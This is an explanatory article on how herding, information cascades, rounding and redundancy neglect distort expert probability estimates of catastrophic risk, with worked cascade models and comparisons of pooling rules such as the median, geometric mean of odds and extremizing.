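# Herding and information cascades in expert estimates of catastrophic risk

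## How expert estimates of catastrophe come to depend on one another

Catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills or harms a large share of humanity, such as a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a loss of human control over artificial intelligence (AI). Existential risk is narrower, covering only events that would end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. Researchers and forecasters estimate the probabilities of these events, and other people cite the estimates when arguing about policy or deciding which problems to work on.

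Experts who estimate catastrophic risk often read the same papers, attend the same conferences and know each other's answers before they give their own. When several of them agree, they may have reached the same estimate separately, or they may be repeating a single judgement. Their agreement justifies much more confidence in the estimate if they reached it separately.

### What a probability of catastrophe means

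Someone who puts 10% on human extinction by 2100 is usually reporting a degree of belief. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, contrast this with a frequency, which an analyst obtains by counting past events. The record of small asteroid strikes gives some guide to large ones, but there is nothing to count for an event that has never happened. Of the 66 sources that Beard and colleagues reviewed, 45% relied at least partly on opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument, including every source on AI. Using a model does not always narrow the range of estimates. Two estimates of the risk that laboratory research on influenza would start a pandemic differed by a factor of more than ten million, although both came from the same simple model.

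Forecasters often express a probability as odds, the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and 1% is odds of 1 to 99. Odds are convenient because new evidence, if separate from what a person already knew, multiplies them by a factor that reflects its strength.

Two people who both estimate a 10% risk of catastrophe may be making different claims. One may mean extinction and the other a disaster that most people survive. The tournament Ezra Karger describes in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* asked about these outcomes separately for this reason. The two people may also differ in whether they assume governments will carry on as they do now or respond as the danger grows.

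### Why outcomes rarely correct the estimates

Weather forecasters find out quickly whether they were right. According to *A self-governing, self-regulating system for assessing scientific predictive power* (2022), it should rain, over a long period, on about 20% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain. A forecaster whose numbers match the record in this way is well calibrated. Tournaments can also give each forecast a penalty. Under the squared-error rule in *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023), a person who says 10% loses 0.81 points (0.9 squared) if the event happens and 0.01 if it does not. Over many questions, better forecasters lose fewer points.

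Forecasts of catastrophe are hard to judge by the forecaster's track record. The predicted date may be decades off, nobody would be left to score a forecast of extinction, and skill at predicting elections may not carry over to events unlike anything in the past. Rarity adds a statistical problem, which Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) illustrate with a thought experiment in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event they face, but one never reports a probability below 1%. They answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. An evaluator using squared error would need about a trillion forecasts from each to be 95% sure that the better forecaster comes out ahead.

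Much of that figure comes from giving the two forecasters different questions. If they answered the same questions, a rough calculation with otherwise unchanged assumptions suggests they would need around a hundred thousand. That is still several hundred times the number in the largest tournament on existential risk. In practice, a track record will not reveal that someone has estimated a one-in-a-million risk at 1%.

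One response is to score forecasters on nearer events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) accepts that nobody can calibrate forecasters directly on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human-level ability in every area, and recommends frequent questions about milestones six to 24 months away. A product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus, replying to Narayanan and Kapoor in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, likewise argues that numerical forecasts make forecasters accountable by showing who consistently predicts AI progress well.

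Readers cannot yet use forecasters' short-range accuracy to decide which long-range estimates to trust. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters, who are people with an excellent record on short-range questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have known answers, and participants' accuracy on those 38 had almost no correlation with their views on risk by 2100. This is a small set of questions covering about three years, so a relationship could still appear when the next group resolves in 2030.

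Forecasters of existential risk have no outcomes to check their estimates against, and little besides each other's estimates to use instead. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposed a substitute for outcomes called reciprocal scoring. Organisers divide highly accurate forecasters into separate teams and reward each team for predicting the other's median forecast, so feedback arrives in days. The method needs rules that prevent collusion and lazy guessing, so that a team does best by working out the true answer and expecting the other team to do the same. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this holds for AI risk, where extra effort would uncover little evidence. They also point out that the medians from the 2022 tournament are now public, which gives later forecasters an obvious number to converge on.

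### How researchers gather the estimates

The main methods differ in how much each contributor sees of other people's answers.

- A one-off survey puts a question to many people once. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 1,321 people answered a question about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports.
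- A staged elicitation is a planned procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts over several rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used one version, the Delphi technique, with 272 experts. In a Delphi study, a facilitator sends panellists an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons so that they can revise their own.
- A tournament gives all participants the same questions and scores them, sometimes after months of discussion.
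- A standing panel returns to the same people at intervals and can repeat old questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists answered again a question about AI's impact on society that they had first met in the summer of 2025.
- A forecasting platform such as Metaculus keeps questions open to the public and usually displays a running combined forecast.
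- A database collects numbers that people have already published. Aird (2020), in *Database of existential risk estimates*, offered a blank spreadsheet alongside the collected numbers, so that readers could write down their own estimates before looking.

Surveying experts does not guarantee independent judgements. Beard and colleagues note that researchers often run surveys at conferences, where respondents can influence each other, and that anonymous remote participation may not solve the problem in a close-knit field. A blind round, in which each person gives an estimate before seeing anyone else's, prevents respondents from being swayed by the other answers in that exercise, but not by estimates they already remember.

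### Independent impressions and deference

Suppose three experts, Ada, Ben and Carla, each put the chance of some catastrophe at 10%. All three started at 1%. Ada then spent a year studying the evidence and moved to 10%. Ben and Carla did no work of their own and took her number because they trust her.

An independent impression is the probability a person would give from the arguments and evidence alone, setting aside what others believe. Ada's is 10%, while Ben's and Carla's are still 1%. An all-things-considered estimate also takes account of what others believe, and all three people now give 10%. Deference is moving one's estimate towards someone else's because of who holds it rather than because of their argument, and it accounts for the whole rise in Ben's and Carla's estimates.

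A reader who does not know that Ben and Carla copied Ada can badly overestimate the risk. Ada's evidence multiplied the odds by 11, from 1:99 (1%) to 1:9 (10%). If Ben and Carla had each found separate evidence of the same strength, a reader who also started at 1% should multiply the odds by 11 three times, which gives about 93%. Since they copied, the reader should multiply only once and stop at 10%.

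Ben may be right to use 10% in his own decisions. Aird (2021), in *Independent impressions*, advises people to act on their all-things-considered beliefs, but also to keep track of their independent impressions and to say which they are reporting. Otherwise a community can end up with beliefs that are too certain and too much alike. In philosophy, *Six Roles for Inclination* describes a person who accepts that the experts are probably right, even though the person's own contrary reasoning still seems correct. It argues that such "inclinations" can make a group of inquirers more accurate.

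It can be hard to tell an independent impression from a belief taken from others. In the discussion under *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022), Clarke says that if Ben reads Ada's argument and finds it convincing, his new estimate is an independent impression even though it matches hers. A commenter objected that people often believe they are weighing technical reasons when they are trusting the speaker, who may also have left out the counterarguments. Robin Hanson had raised a different difficulty years earlier, according to the EA Forum's *Independent impression*. If one person has just looked up a fact in an encyclopedia and another vaguely remembers having done so, it is unclear which of them holds an impression and which a belief taken from others. Asking experts for their independent impressions should therefore recover some of the information they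 hold separately, but probably not all of it.

### Why estimates agree

Herding means that estimates are closer together than the forecasters' separate evidence warrants, whatever the cause. Identifying herding requires some knowledge of what each forecaster knew separately, but often only the final estimates are public. Five different causes can produce the same cluster, and not all of them are errors.

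Shared evidence is the most innocent reason that expert estimates depend on one another. Experts who have read the same report may arrive at similar figures without knowing what anyone else thinks. If the report is wrong, they are all likely to be wrong. Beard and colleagues note more generally that averaging can cancel biases that differ between people, but that large groups often share the same biases.

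People also learn from each other for good reasons. A patient with a minor ailment can sensibly take a doctor's advice without checking the reasoning, and a forecaster can do the same by moving towards the estimate of a colleague who knows more. But the group loses information when someone reports only a borrowed number and withholds their independent estimate. In an information cascade, people who see earlier choices do best to copy them regardless of their own evidence, so that evidence never becomes public. LessWrong's *Information Cascades* stresses that each step may be rational for the individual while the resulting community opinion fails to reflect reality.

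Redundancy neglect, or double counting, is the error of treating several estimates as separate evidence when they rest partly on the same source, as the reader who arrives at 93% does. Clarke suspected that this was happening in discussions of when advanced AI will arrive, with everyone updating on everyone else although the underlying knowledge came from perhaps ten people. Clarke had not measured this, but launched a survey to find out whom people were deferring to.

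Anchoring occurs when a number people have already seen shifts their later estimates toward it, even if the number carries little information. Unlike deference, it does not require trust in the source. Aird worried that people would anchor on published estimates of existential risk because there were so few of them, and hoped that a database would show readers many conflicting numbers whose effects would partly cancel out. Experiments can test whether this happens.

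Concern for reputation changes what people report, even when it doesn't change what they believe. Beard and colleagues describe an elicitation in which David Manheim asked infectious-disease experts about a natural disease that kills a billion people. The experts did not want to be quoted because they thought even discussing such events could harm their reputations. Participants in a Delphi study may likewise adjust their answers to avoid upsetting a consensus. Reputational pressure may also push estimates up. Narayanan and Kapoor think that stating a high probability of AI catastrophe has become a way to signal commitment within the AI safety community.

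Agreement alone does not show which of these causes produced it. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the question from the 2023 survey to 241 language models. The middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8% for the models, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers. Newer models agreed with each other more closely than older ones. Kauk considers independent judgement unlikely, since the models may have learned from the same published estimates, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Similar training methods could also have drawn the answers together. Kauk does not rule out that newer models have better knowledge of what AI systems can do. The cluster is compatible with all three explanations, and the cause of a cluster of human answers at 10% would be similarly hard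 to identify.

Anyone who wants to rely on estimates of catastrophe needs to know whether experts herd in practice, which shouldn't be assumed. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments, yet neither group materially changed the other's views. Readers also need to know whether combining the estimates helps or hurts. A pooling rule, a formula that turns several probabilities into one, can cancel separate errors but may count a copied error several times. The remaining question is whether experts should publish their numbers at all, since each one informs readers but is also another figure the next expert sees before answering.

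## Models of how a sequence of estimates goes wrong

Economists have modelled what happens when people form opinions one after another and can see what earlier people concluded. In some models, everybody reasons correctly, but the group stops learning because people can only choose between a few options. In others, people can report any probability, but they overlook that earlier reports rest partly on the same information, so the group can become certain of something false.

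### Experts who can only say "serious" or "minor"

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, modelled people who decide one after another whether to adopt a new behaviour. The same model fits experts who must each declare a hazard serious or minor. The two possibilities start out equally likely. Each expert privately receives one piece of evidence, called a signal, which points to the truth with probability *p* greater than one half. Errors in the signals are independent of one another. The experts speak in a fixed order and hear every earlier declaration, but not the signals behind them. Each expert wants only to be right.

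*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) surveys the work that followed and goes through the sequence person by person.

- The first expert has only a signal to go on and follows it, so everyone else can work out what it was.
- The second expert weighs that signal against their own. If the two agree, the second expert repeats the first declaration. If they conflict, they cancel out, and the second expert tosses a coin.
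- The third expert may have heard "serious" twice. The first declaration certainly came from a "serious" signal and the second probably did. Together they outweigh any single signal, so the third expert says "serious" even if their own evidence points to "minor". This is an information cascade.
- The fourth expert knows that the third would have said "serious" regardless, and so learns nothing from it. The fourth is in exactly the third expert's position and does the same, as does everyone afterwards.
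- If the first two experts disagree, their signals cancel out and the third expert starts afresh.

Suppose *p* is 0.7 and the hazard really is serious. For the first two experts both to say so, the first signal must be right, which has probability 0.7. The second expert must then either receive a correct signal (0.7) or receive a wrong one and win the coin toss (0.15). Multiplying 0.7 by 0.85 gives 0.595. By the same reasoning, both say "minor" with probability 0.3 × 0.65, or 0.195. In the remaining 21% of cases they disagree, and the next pair faces the same chances. A cascade is therefore correct with probability 0.595 ÷ (0.595 + 0.195), or about 75%. For any *p*, the formula is:

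P(correct cascade) = *p*(*p* + 1) / [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)]

An expert who ignored everyone else would be right 70% of the time. Listening to the others adds only five percentage points, however many experts there are. If the experts announced their signals instead of their verdicts, a group of 25 could follow the majority and be right about 98% of the time, and a larger group would approach certainty. Cascades also begin quickly. The chance that ten experts speak without starting one is 0.21 to the fifth power, or about 0.04%.

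The 75% chance that a cascade is correct depends on what experts do when the evidence is balanced. In a revised edition of the survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues assume that undecided experts follow their own signals instead of tossing a coin. Two matching declarations then always come from two matching signals, and the formula becomes *p*²/[*p*² + (1 − *p*)²], which is 84% when *p* is 0.7. Although the signals are no more accurate than before, the chance rises by nine points because undecided experts now always reveal theirs, which doesn't make their own declarations any less likely to be right.

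Overconfidence can also help. People who overrate their own evidence act on it when a better judge would have copied earlier estimates, so later estimators learn something about that evidence. This supports asking experts for their independent impressions, even if their all-things-considered estimates are more accurate.

The order in which people speak can matter more than the evidence they hold. Banerjee (1992), who developed a similar model independently, used the example of two restaurants. In Eyster and Rabin's retelling (*Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, 2010), diners begin by thinking that restaurant A has a 51% chance of being better. The first diner's evidence favours A. The second diner's evidence favours B, but it only cancels out the first diner's, and the initial 51% tips the choice to A. Everyone else reasons the same way, so even if the other 99 diners in a group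 of 100 all had evidence for B, all 100 would eat at A.

A slightly better-informed first speaker can make the group less accurate. Suppose the first expert's signal is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%. The second expert defers to the first, and everyone after does the same, so the group is right 71% of the time, compared with 75% if the first expert were no better informed than the rest. An early public announcement can have the same effect. According to the survey, judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in reverse order of seniority, and some US Navy courts still use a similar order. This prevents junior judges from deferring to senior ones.

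### Why a long cascade is easy to break

The evidence behind a cascade stays the same as it grows, even though the cascade looks more impressive. When *p* is 0.7, two declarations of "serious" give odds of 0.595 to 0.195, or about 3 to 1, in favour of that conclusion, and a thousand further declarations leave those odds unchanged. A single signal gives odds of 0.7 to 0.3, or about 2.3 to 1. An expert with a contrary signal therefore puts the odds at only about 1.3 to 1 in favour of "serious", but still goes along with the crowd.

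Now suppose somebody publishes the result of a test that is right only 60% of the time, and it points to "minor". This divides the odds in favour of "serious" by 1.5, to about 2 to 1. The next expert whose private signal also points to "minor" will judge "minor" more likely and say so. Experts' declarations then depend on their own evidence again, and the group resumes learning. Bikhchandani and colleagues showed in 1992 that public information weaker than one person's private signal can break a cascade this way, even if millions of people have joined it.

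They also calculated how occasional public information would affect a line of 1,000 people, using signals that are right 75% of the time. With no public information, the last person is in a correct cascade 81% of the time. An average of one public signal per 1,000 people raises this to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%.

Agreement is harder to overturn if people punish dissent, because each new supporter increases the punishment for dissenting, or if many people have found separate evidence for the same conclusion. If experts in a field all changed their minds after one modest finding, their earlier agreement would look more like a cascade, although they might all have been close to changing their minds for other reasons.

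The basic result still holds when signals vary in strength. If people choose between two options and the strength of their evidence is limited, their choices will never reveal more information than two of the strongest possible signals would. If there is no limit, someone will eventually receive evidence strong enough to overturn a mistaken consensus, and the group will settle on the truth, though this may take a very long time. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that no data could distinguish a world where decisive evidence is extremely rare from one where it doesn't exist.

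### When experts report probabilities

Experts on catastrophic risk often give numbers, and a reader can learn far more from a number than from a choice between two words. Suppose one expert reports 10%, and another who has seen this reports 25%. The odds have gone from 1:9 to 1:3, so a reader can infer that the second expert's evidence tripled them. If everyone reasons correctly, a reader can recover each expert's evidence this way. The latest report also includes all the information in the earlier ones, so the reader can adopt it.

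Lee (1993), in *On the convergence of informational cascades*, studied when people's choices reveal enough for the group to learn the truth. If people can choose any point on a continuous scale and their penalty is the square of their error, each person does best to report exactly what they believe. Any change in belief then changes the report, and the reports converge on the truth as more people choose in turn. If the scale has only a limited number of points, at least one of them is the best choice for a whole range of beliefs, and a wrong cascade can form there.

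People can still herd on a continuous scale if the rewards are badly designed. In Banerjee's main model, people could choose any point between 0 and 1 but were rewarded only for choosing the correct one exactly. An earlier person's choice had some chance of being exactly right, while a point slightly to one side had almost none, so people copied precisely. Forecasters who face a squared-error penalty have no such reason to copy, because the penalty for a near miss is small.

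In practice, people who could report any number often round it. Bikhchandani and colleagues study this with a model in which the truth is either 0 or 1 and people choose from *M* evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1. With three choices, they can report 0, 0.5 or 1. The measure of failure is the square root of the average squared distance between the final report and the truth. It is 0 for a group that always finds the truth and 0.5 for a group that always answers 0.5.

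When people have only two choices and each person's signal is right 70% of the time, the error is about 0.39. Adding a middle option of 0.5 raises the error to 0.5, because the group then learns nothing from anyone's answer. The first person believes one answer has a 70% chance of being right, so choosing it has an expected penalty of 0.3, while choosing 0.5 has a penalty of only 0.25. That person therefore chooses 0.5 whatever their evidence, and so does everyone who follows.

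With five choices, the error falls below 0.2. Someone who believes 70% can say 0.75, and someone who believes 30% can say 0.25, so their reports reveal their signals. In the model, the group keeps learning until signals on one side outnumber those on the other by four, at which point it is wrong only about 3% of the time.

Weak evidence requires a much finer scale. If signals are right only 51% of the time, going from three choices to 49 doesn't help. The 49 choices are about two percentage points apart, so a person who believes 51% still rounds to 50%. Everyone reports 50%, and even thousands of reports reveal none of the evidence behind them. If most new evidence about catastrophic risk is weak, as seems plausible, rounding could hide much of it.

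The effect of rounding depends on the size of the estimate. Suppose experts round to the nearest 5%, and the latest report is 10%. The next expert will also say 10% unless their evidence raises the odds by at least 29% or cuts them by at least 27%. A long series of 10% answers might therefore come from people who each had some reason to go higher. Rounding to whole percentages mostly solves this problem at 10%, but not at 1%. An expert who starts at 1% and sees evidence that halves the odds moves to just over 0.5%, which rounds back to 1%.

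A limit on the values people can report can hide even strong evidence. The revised survey gives the example of a scale that stops at 0.75, where everyone with a higher belief gives the same answer and a cascade can begin. Similarly, if the members of a group never went below 1%, like the hypothetical forecaster in Narayanan and Kapoor's thought experiment, their estimates of a one-in-a-million risk would stay at 1% however much reassuring evidence they saw.

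There is a limit to how wrong people can be if they reason correctly. Suppose that a claim starts with probability π. Eyster and Rabin prove that, if the claim is false, the chance that a given person comes to believe it with probability *q* or more is at most:

[π/(1 − π)] × [(1 − *q*)/*q*]

When a rational person believes something with probability *q* or more, it must be true at least a fraction *q* of the time. If a claim is false, a person who starts at 50% can therefore become 99% sure of it at most one time in 99. If a catastrophe is not going to happen, a person who starts at 1% can reach 20% at most about 4% of the time. These limits hold however people learn from each other and whatever numbers they report, so a rational cascade cannot explain frequent, confident mistakes.

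### Readers who count the same evidence more than once

Eyster and Rabin's explanation is redundancy neglect. In their model, people can report any probability, everyone sees all the earlier reports, and private signals are sometimes extremely strong. A group that reasoned correctly under these conditions would always learn the truth eventually. The people in the model reason correctly except that they treat each earlier report as if it reflected only one person's private evidence, forgetting that that person had also read the reports before it.

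Separate pieces of evidence multiply the odds, so they add when measured by the logarithm of the odds. The first expert's report contains only that expert's signal. The second expert correctly adds a new signal to the first report. The third expert adds a new signal to the sum of both reports, and so counts the first signal twice, because both reports contain it.

The fourth expert adds up three reports, which contain the first signal once, once and twice, for a total of four. For the fifth expert the total is 1 + 1 + 2 + 4, or eight. The full pattern is:

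| Expert reporting | Weight on signal 1 | Signal 2 | Signal 3 | Signal 4 | Signal 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | | | | |
| Second | 1 | 1 | | | |
| Third | 2 | 1 | 1 | | |
| Fourth | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | |
| Fifth | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

From the third expert onwards, the first signal receives half of all the weight, and the tenth expert counts it 256 times. In general, expert *t* counts the signal of an earlier expert *k* 2^(*t* − 1 − *k*) times. (The exponent printed in the introduction to Eyster and Rabin's paper is too high by one and conflicts with the example beside it, but their formal derivation has the correct version.)

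If the early signals mislead, later ones may never correct the error. In Eyster and Rabin's main simulation, a claim is true, and each person receives a signal that can be weak or very strong but usually favours the truth. By the tenth person, 11% of the groups that neglect redundancy put the probability of the claim at 5% or less, compared with 0.2% of the groups that reason correctly. In the long run, about 11% of the groups that neglect redundancy become completely certain that the claim is false.

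These groups also reach confident beliefs faster. After ten people, only 0.3% of them still hold a probability between 5% and 95%, against 6% of the groups that reason correctly. A reader who takes rapid convergence as a sign of strong evidence would therefore find the less reliable groups more convincing. Crowd size can mislead in the same way. A diner who neglects redundancy treats 98 out of 100 people choosing a restaurant as overwhelming evidence, while one who reasons correctly is no more impressed by that than by four out of six.

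Eyster and Rabin also show that a claim is suspect if people's confidence in it stays high without approaching certainty. Suppose that many people in a row put its probability between 90% and 99%. The earlier reports combined should have moved each of them above 99%, and only contrary evidence of their own could have held them back. The claim is then more likely to be false than true.

Seeing other people's estimates can even leave a group worse off than knowing nothing. Suppose the penalty is the fourth power of the error, which weights large errors heavily. A person who always answers 50% gets a penalty of 1/16 each time. Groups that neglect redundancy end up certain and wrong about one time in nine, with a penalty of 1 each time, so their average penalty is about 1/9. Under the ordinary squared-error penalty, their average is still about 1/9, but always answering 50% gives a worse penalty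 of 1/4.

Fresh evidence does not reliably correct the problem. In another version of the model, three people take turns indefinitely and receive a new signal each time. Each could eventually learn the truth by ignoring the other two. They remember their own past reports and don't double count them, so the weight on early signals grows by a factor of about 1.6 at each step instead of 2, but all three can still become certain of a falsehood. This version resembles a panel whose members repeatedly update their estimates after seeing each other's.

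The error disappears if each person sees only the report just before theirs. That report contains all the earlier evidence, counted once, and the reader has no other report to combine with it. People who see two or more earlier reports can double count again. Showing experts more of the previous estimates could therefore make the experts less accurate, unless they understand how one estimate influenced the next.

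Economists have reached different conclusions about how much neglect causes lasting errors. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2015), in *Naive Social Learning, Mislearning, and Unlearning*, report that people in Eyster and Rabin's setting can become certain of something false even if they overcount earlier signals only slightly. Bohren (2014), in *Informational Herding with Model Misspecification*, models a population where only some people can see others' past choices, and the rest act on their own evidence. Those who can see past choices misjudge how common people like themselves are. In the published version, Bohren (2016) shows that they still learn the truth if this misjudgement is small, but that larger misjudgements can produce lasting errors. The results probably differ because the people in Bohren's model who can't see others' choices keep adding independent evidence.

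A large group that answers before seeing anyone else's view can give later readers some protection against reaching a wrong conclusion. With only two possibilities, the group's combined answers almost always point to the right one, so later readers exaggerate a correct conclusion. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin show that this protection can fail with more than two possibilities.

In one example, investors compare two projects, one of which is slightly better. The first generation chooses independently, and the second correctly infers from its choices which project is better, so all of them choose it. The third generation sees this unanimous choice, treats each investor's decision as independent evidence, and concludes that the gap between the projects is as large as possible. Similarly, if experts agreed that one hazard was somewhat more likely than another, readers could mistake their agreement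 for evidence that it was much more likely.

### Five experts and a 1% risk

A small example shows how redundancy neglect could affect an estimate of catastrophic risk. Five experts begin with a 1% probability, or odds of 1 to 99. The first finds evidence that triples the odds, and each of the other four finds separate evidence that halves them. They report in order, and each sees all the earlier estimates.

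Correct reasoning multiplies the starting odds by 3 once and by ½ four times, for a combined factor of 3/16. The odds fall to about 1 to 528, a probability of 0.19%. The group ends up less worried than it began because four of the five experts found reassuring evidence.

An expert who neglects redundancy measures how far each earlier report is from the shared 1% and treats the whole difference as new evidence.

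| Expert | Own evidence | Correct report | How an expert who neglects redundancy multiplies the starting odds | Resulting report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | × 3 | 2.9% | 3 | 2.9% |
| Second | × ½ | 1.5% | 3 × ½ = 1.5 | 1.5% |
| Third | × ½ | 0.75% | 3 × 1.5 × ½ = 2.25 | 2.2% |
| Fourth | × ½ | 0.38% | 3 × 1.5 × 2.25 × ½ = 5.06 | 4.9% |
| Fifth | × ½ | 0.19% | 3 × 1.5 × 2.25 × 5.06 × ½ = 25.6 | 20.6% |

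The fifth report is more than 100 times too high. The weights derived earlier give the same answer. The fifth expert counts the tripling eight times and the four halvings 4, 2, 1 and 1 times, for a total of eight, and 3⁸ ÷ 2⁸ is about 25.6. A sixth expert with the same reassuring evidence would report 87%.

The order of the reports determines the direction of the error. If the four experts with reassuring evidence reported first and the one with alarming evidence reported last, the final estimate would be about one in a million, although the correct answer would still be 0.19%. Redundancy neglect exaggerates whatever the early evidence suggests, so it is not by itself a reason to think that published estimates of catastrophe are too high.

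For the estimates to climb, the first expert's evidence also has to be stronger than each later expert's. From the second report onwards, the multipliers in the example are 1.5, 2.25, 5.06 and 25.6. Each is the square of the one before, and they grow because the first of them is above 1. If the first expert's evidence had only doubled the odds, the second expert's would have cancelled it exactly, and every later report would have been 1%. If it had been weaker than that, the reports would have fallen, as they should.

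The example assumes complete neglect, which Eyster and Rabin present as a deliberate simplification. A real fifth expert might well find it odd to quadruple the previous estimate after finding reassuring evidence. Laboratory experiments suggest that people do neglect redundancy, but to varying degrees. If each expert gave the latest report full weight and the older ones half weight, the fifth report would be about 1.7%. That is much lower than 20.6%, but it is still nine times too high, and it is above the original 1% when it should be below it.

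Another assumption is that the four pieces of reassuring evidence are separate. If all four experts had read the same study, the odds should be multiplied by only 3 × ½, and the correct answer would be 1.5% instead of 0.19%.

The experts must also share a known starting point and report honestly, although concern for reputation or a prize may lead forecasters to report numbers that differ from what they believe. Finally, the estimates grow explosively because the experts multiply the evidence in every report. If each expert instead averaged the earlier reports (using the geometric mean of their odds) and then adjusted the result for their own evidence, the fifth report would be about 0.7%, which is still nearly four times too high. Averaging prevents the explosive growth but leaves the first expert with too much influence.

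## What pooling rules do with copied information

Suppose Ada, Ben and Carla each put the chance of a catastrophe at 10%. Any rule for pooling their estimates into a single figure assumes something about how much of their evidence overlaps. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, illustrate this with coins. Someone draws a coin at random from a basket containing a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Two forecasters each see a flip of that coin come up heads, and each correctly concludes that it has a 2/3 chance of being two-headed. The combined probability is still 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but 4/5 if they saw different flips. Both forecasters report 2/3 either way, so a formula that uses only their reports cannot be right in both cases.

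### The main rules

- The mean is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of people.
- The median is the middle probability when they stand in order, or the midpoint of the middle two.
- The geometric mean of odds takes more steps: convert each probability to odds, multiply the *n* odds together, take the *n*th root and convert back to a probability.
- The odds-multiplying rule leaves out the root. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, call it Upco (a credence is a degree of belief).
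- Extremizing moves a pooled probability further from 50%, or from a stated base rate, because each contributor held only part of the evidence.

If all three experts say 10%, the mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds are all 10%. None of these rules can produce a result outside the range of the experts' estimates. This limit is reasonable if the experts all looked at the same evidence and differ only through small mistakes, which Satopää and colleagues describe as the usual justification for averaging.

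In its simplest form, Upco multiplies the odds from the same three reports, each 1 to 9, and gets 1 to 729, or 0.14%. This version assumes that a person with no evidence would say 50%, so it counts each report of 10% as separate evidence against the event. That assumption makes little sense for an event everyone thought unlikely from the start.

Easwaran and colleagues therefore allow a different starting point. In their example, three friends are planning a day at the beach in Southern California, where it is sunny 80% of the time. If all three say 80%, none of them has learned anything about Saturday in particular, and the pooled figure should stay at 80%. If the starting odds are *d* and the reported odds are *o*₁ to *o*ₙ, the adjusted rule is:

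pooled odds = *d* × (*o*₁/*d*) × (*o*₂/*d*) × … × (*o*ₙ/*d*)

With a starting point of 1%, the three reports of 10% combine to 93%. This is right only if Ada, Ben and Carla each found separate evidence.

Extremizing covers the cases in between. If *G* is the geometric mean of the reported odds and *a* is the extremizing factor, then:

pooled odds = *d* × (*G*/*d*)^*a*

A factor of 1 leaves the geometric mean unchanged, and a factor of *n* gives the odds-multiplying rule. The factor therefore roughly represents the number of separate bodies of evidence behind the reports.

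| Rule applied to three reports of 10% | Result | Assumption about the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, median or geometric mean of odds | 10% | All three have the same evidence |
| Extremizing by a factor of 2 from 1% | 55% | The three have as much evidence as two separate experts |
| Multiplying odds from 1% | 93% | They share only the starting point of 1% |
| Multiplying odds from 50% | 0.14% | They share only a starting point of 50% |

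Multiplying odds can give too high an estimate even when the experts' evidence is separate. Suppose two experts agree that a hazard has either a 1% or a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and think the two figures equally likely, so both start with an estimate of 5.5%. Each then finds separate evidence that favours the higher figure by 3 to 1, and reports 7.75%. Together their evidence favours it by 9 to 1, so the correct estimate is 9.1%. Multiplying the starting odds of catastrophe by the factor by which each expert's odds rose gives 10.8%, which is more than either expert thinks possible.

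Easwaran and colleagues discuss a similar problem with a biased coin, and recommend applying Upco to the competing hypotheses about the chance rather than to the event itself. *Updating on the Evidence of Others* (2024) supports this approach and cites a proof by Dietrich that, for opinions about an objective chance, Upco in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own.

### Ten estimates and five copies

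Ten experts give these probabilities of a catastrophe: 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10% and 50%. Five more people with no evidence of their own then join the panel and repeat a number they have heard.

| Estimates in the pool | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original ten | 8.5% | 3.5% | 2.8% |
| With five copies of 1% | 6.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| With five copies of 10% | 9.0% | 10.0% | 4.3% |
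| With five copies of 50% | 22.3% | 10.0% | 8.5% |

Adding five copies of the 10% estimate nearly triples the median. People often choose the median because it is robust to outliers, and the expert who said 50% could have said 99% without changing it. But the median depends on how many estimates are on each side of it, and copying changes those counts. Of the original ten experts, five said 2% or less and five said 5% or more, so the median fell between 2% and 5%. With five more estimates above that gap, the median is the eighth of 15, which is 10%.

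The mean hardly moves in this case because 10% is close to 8.5%. Copies of an extreme number, such as 50%, would move it much more. Even before any copying, the one expert who said 50% contributes five of the mean's 8.5 percentage points. The geometric mean of odds is more sensitive to very low estimates. If the most optimistic expert changed their answer from one in a thousand to one in a million, the geometric mean would fall from 2.8% to 1.4%, while the mean would fall by only a hundredth of a percentage point. A single report of exactly zero would reduce the geometric mean to zero.

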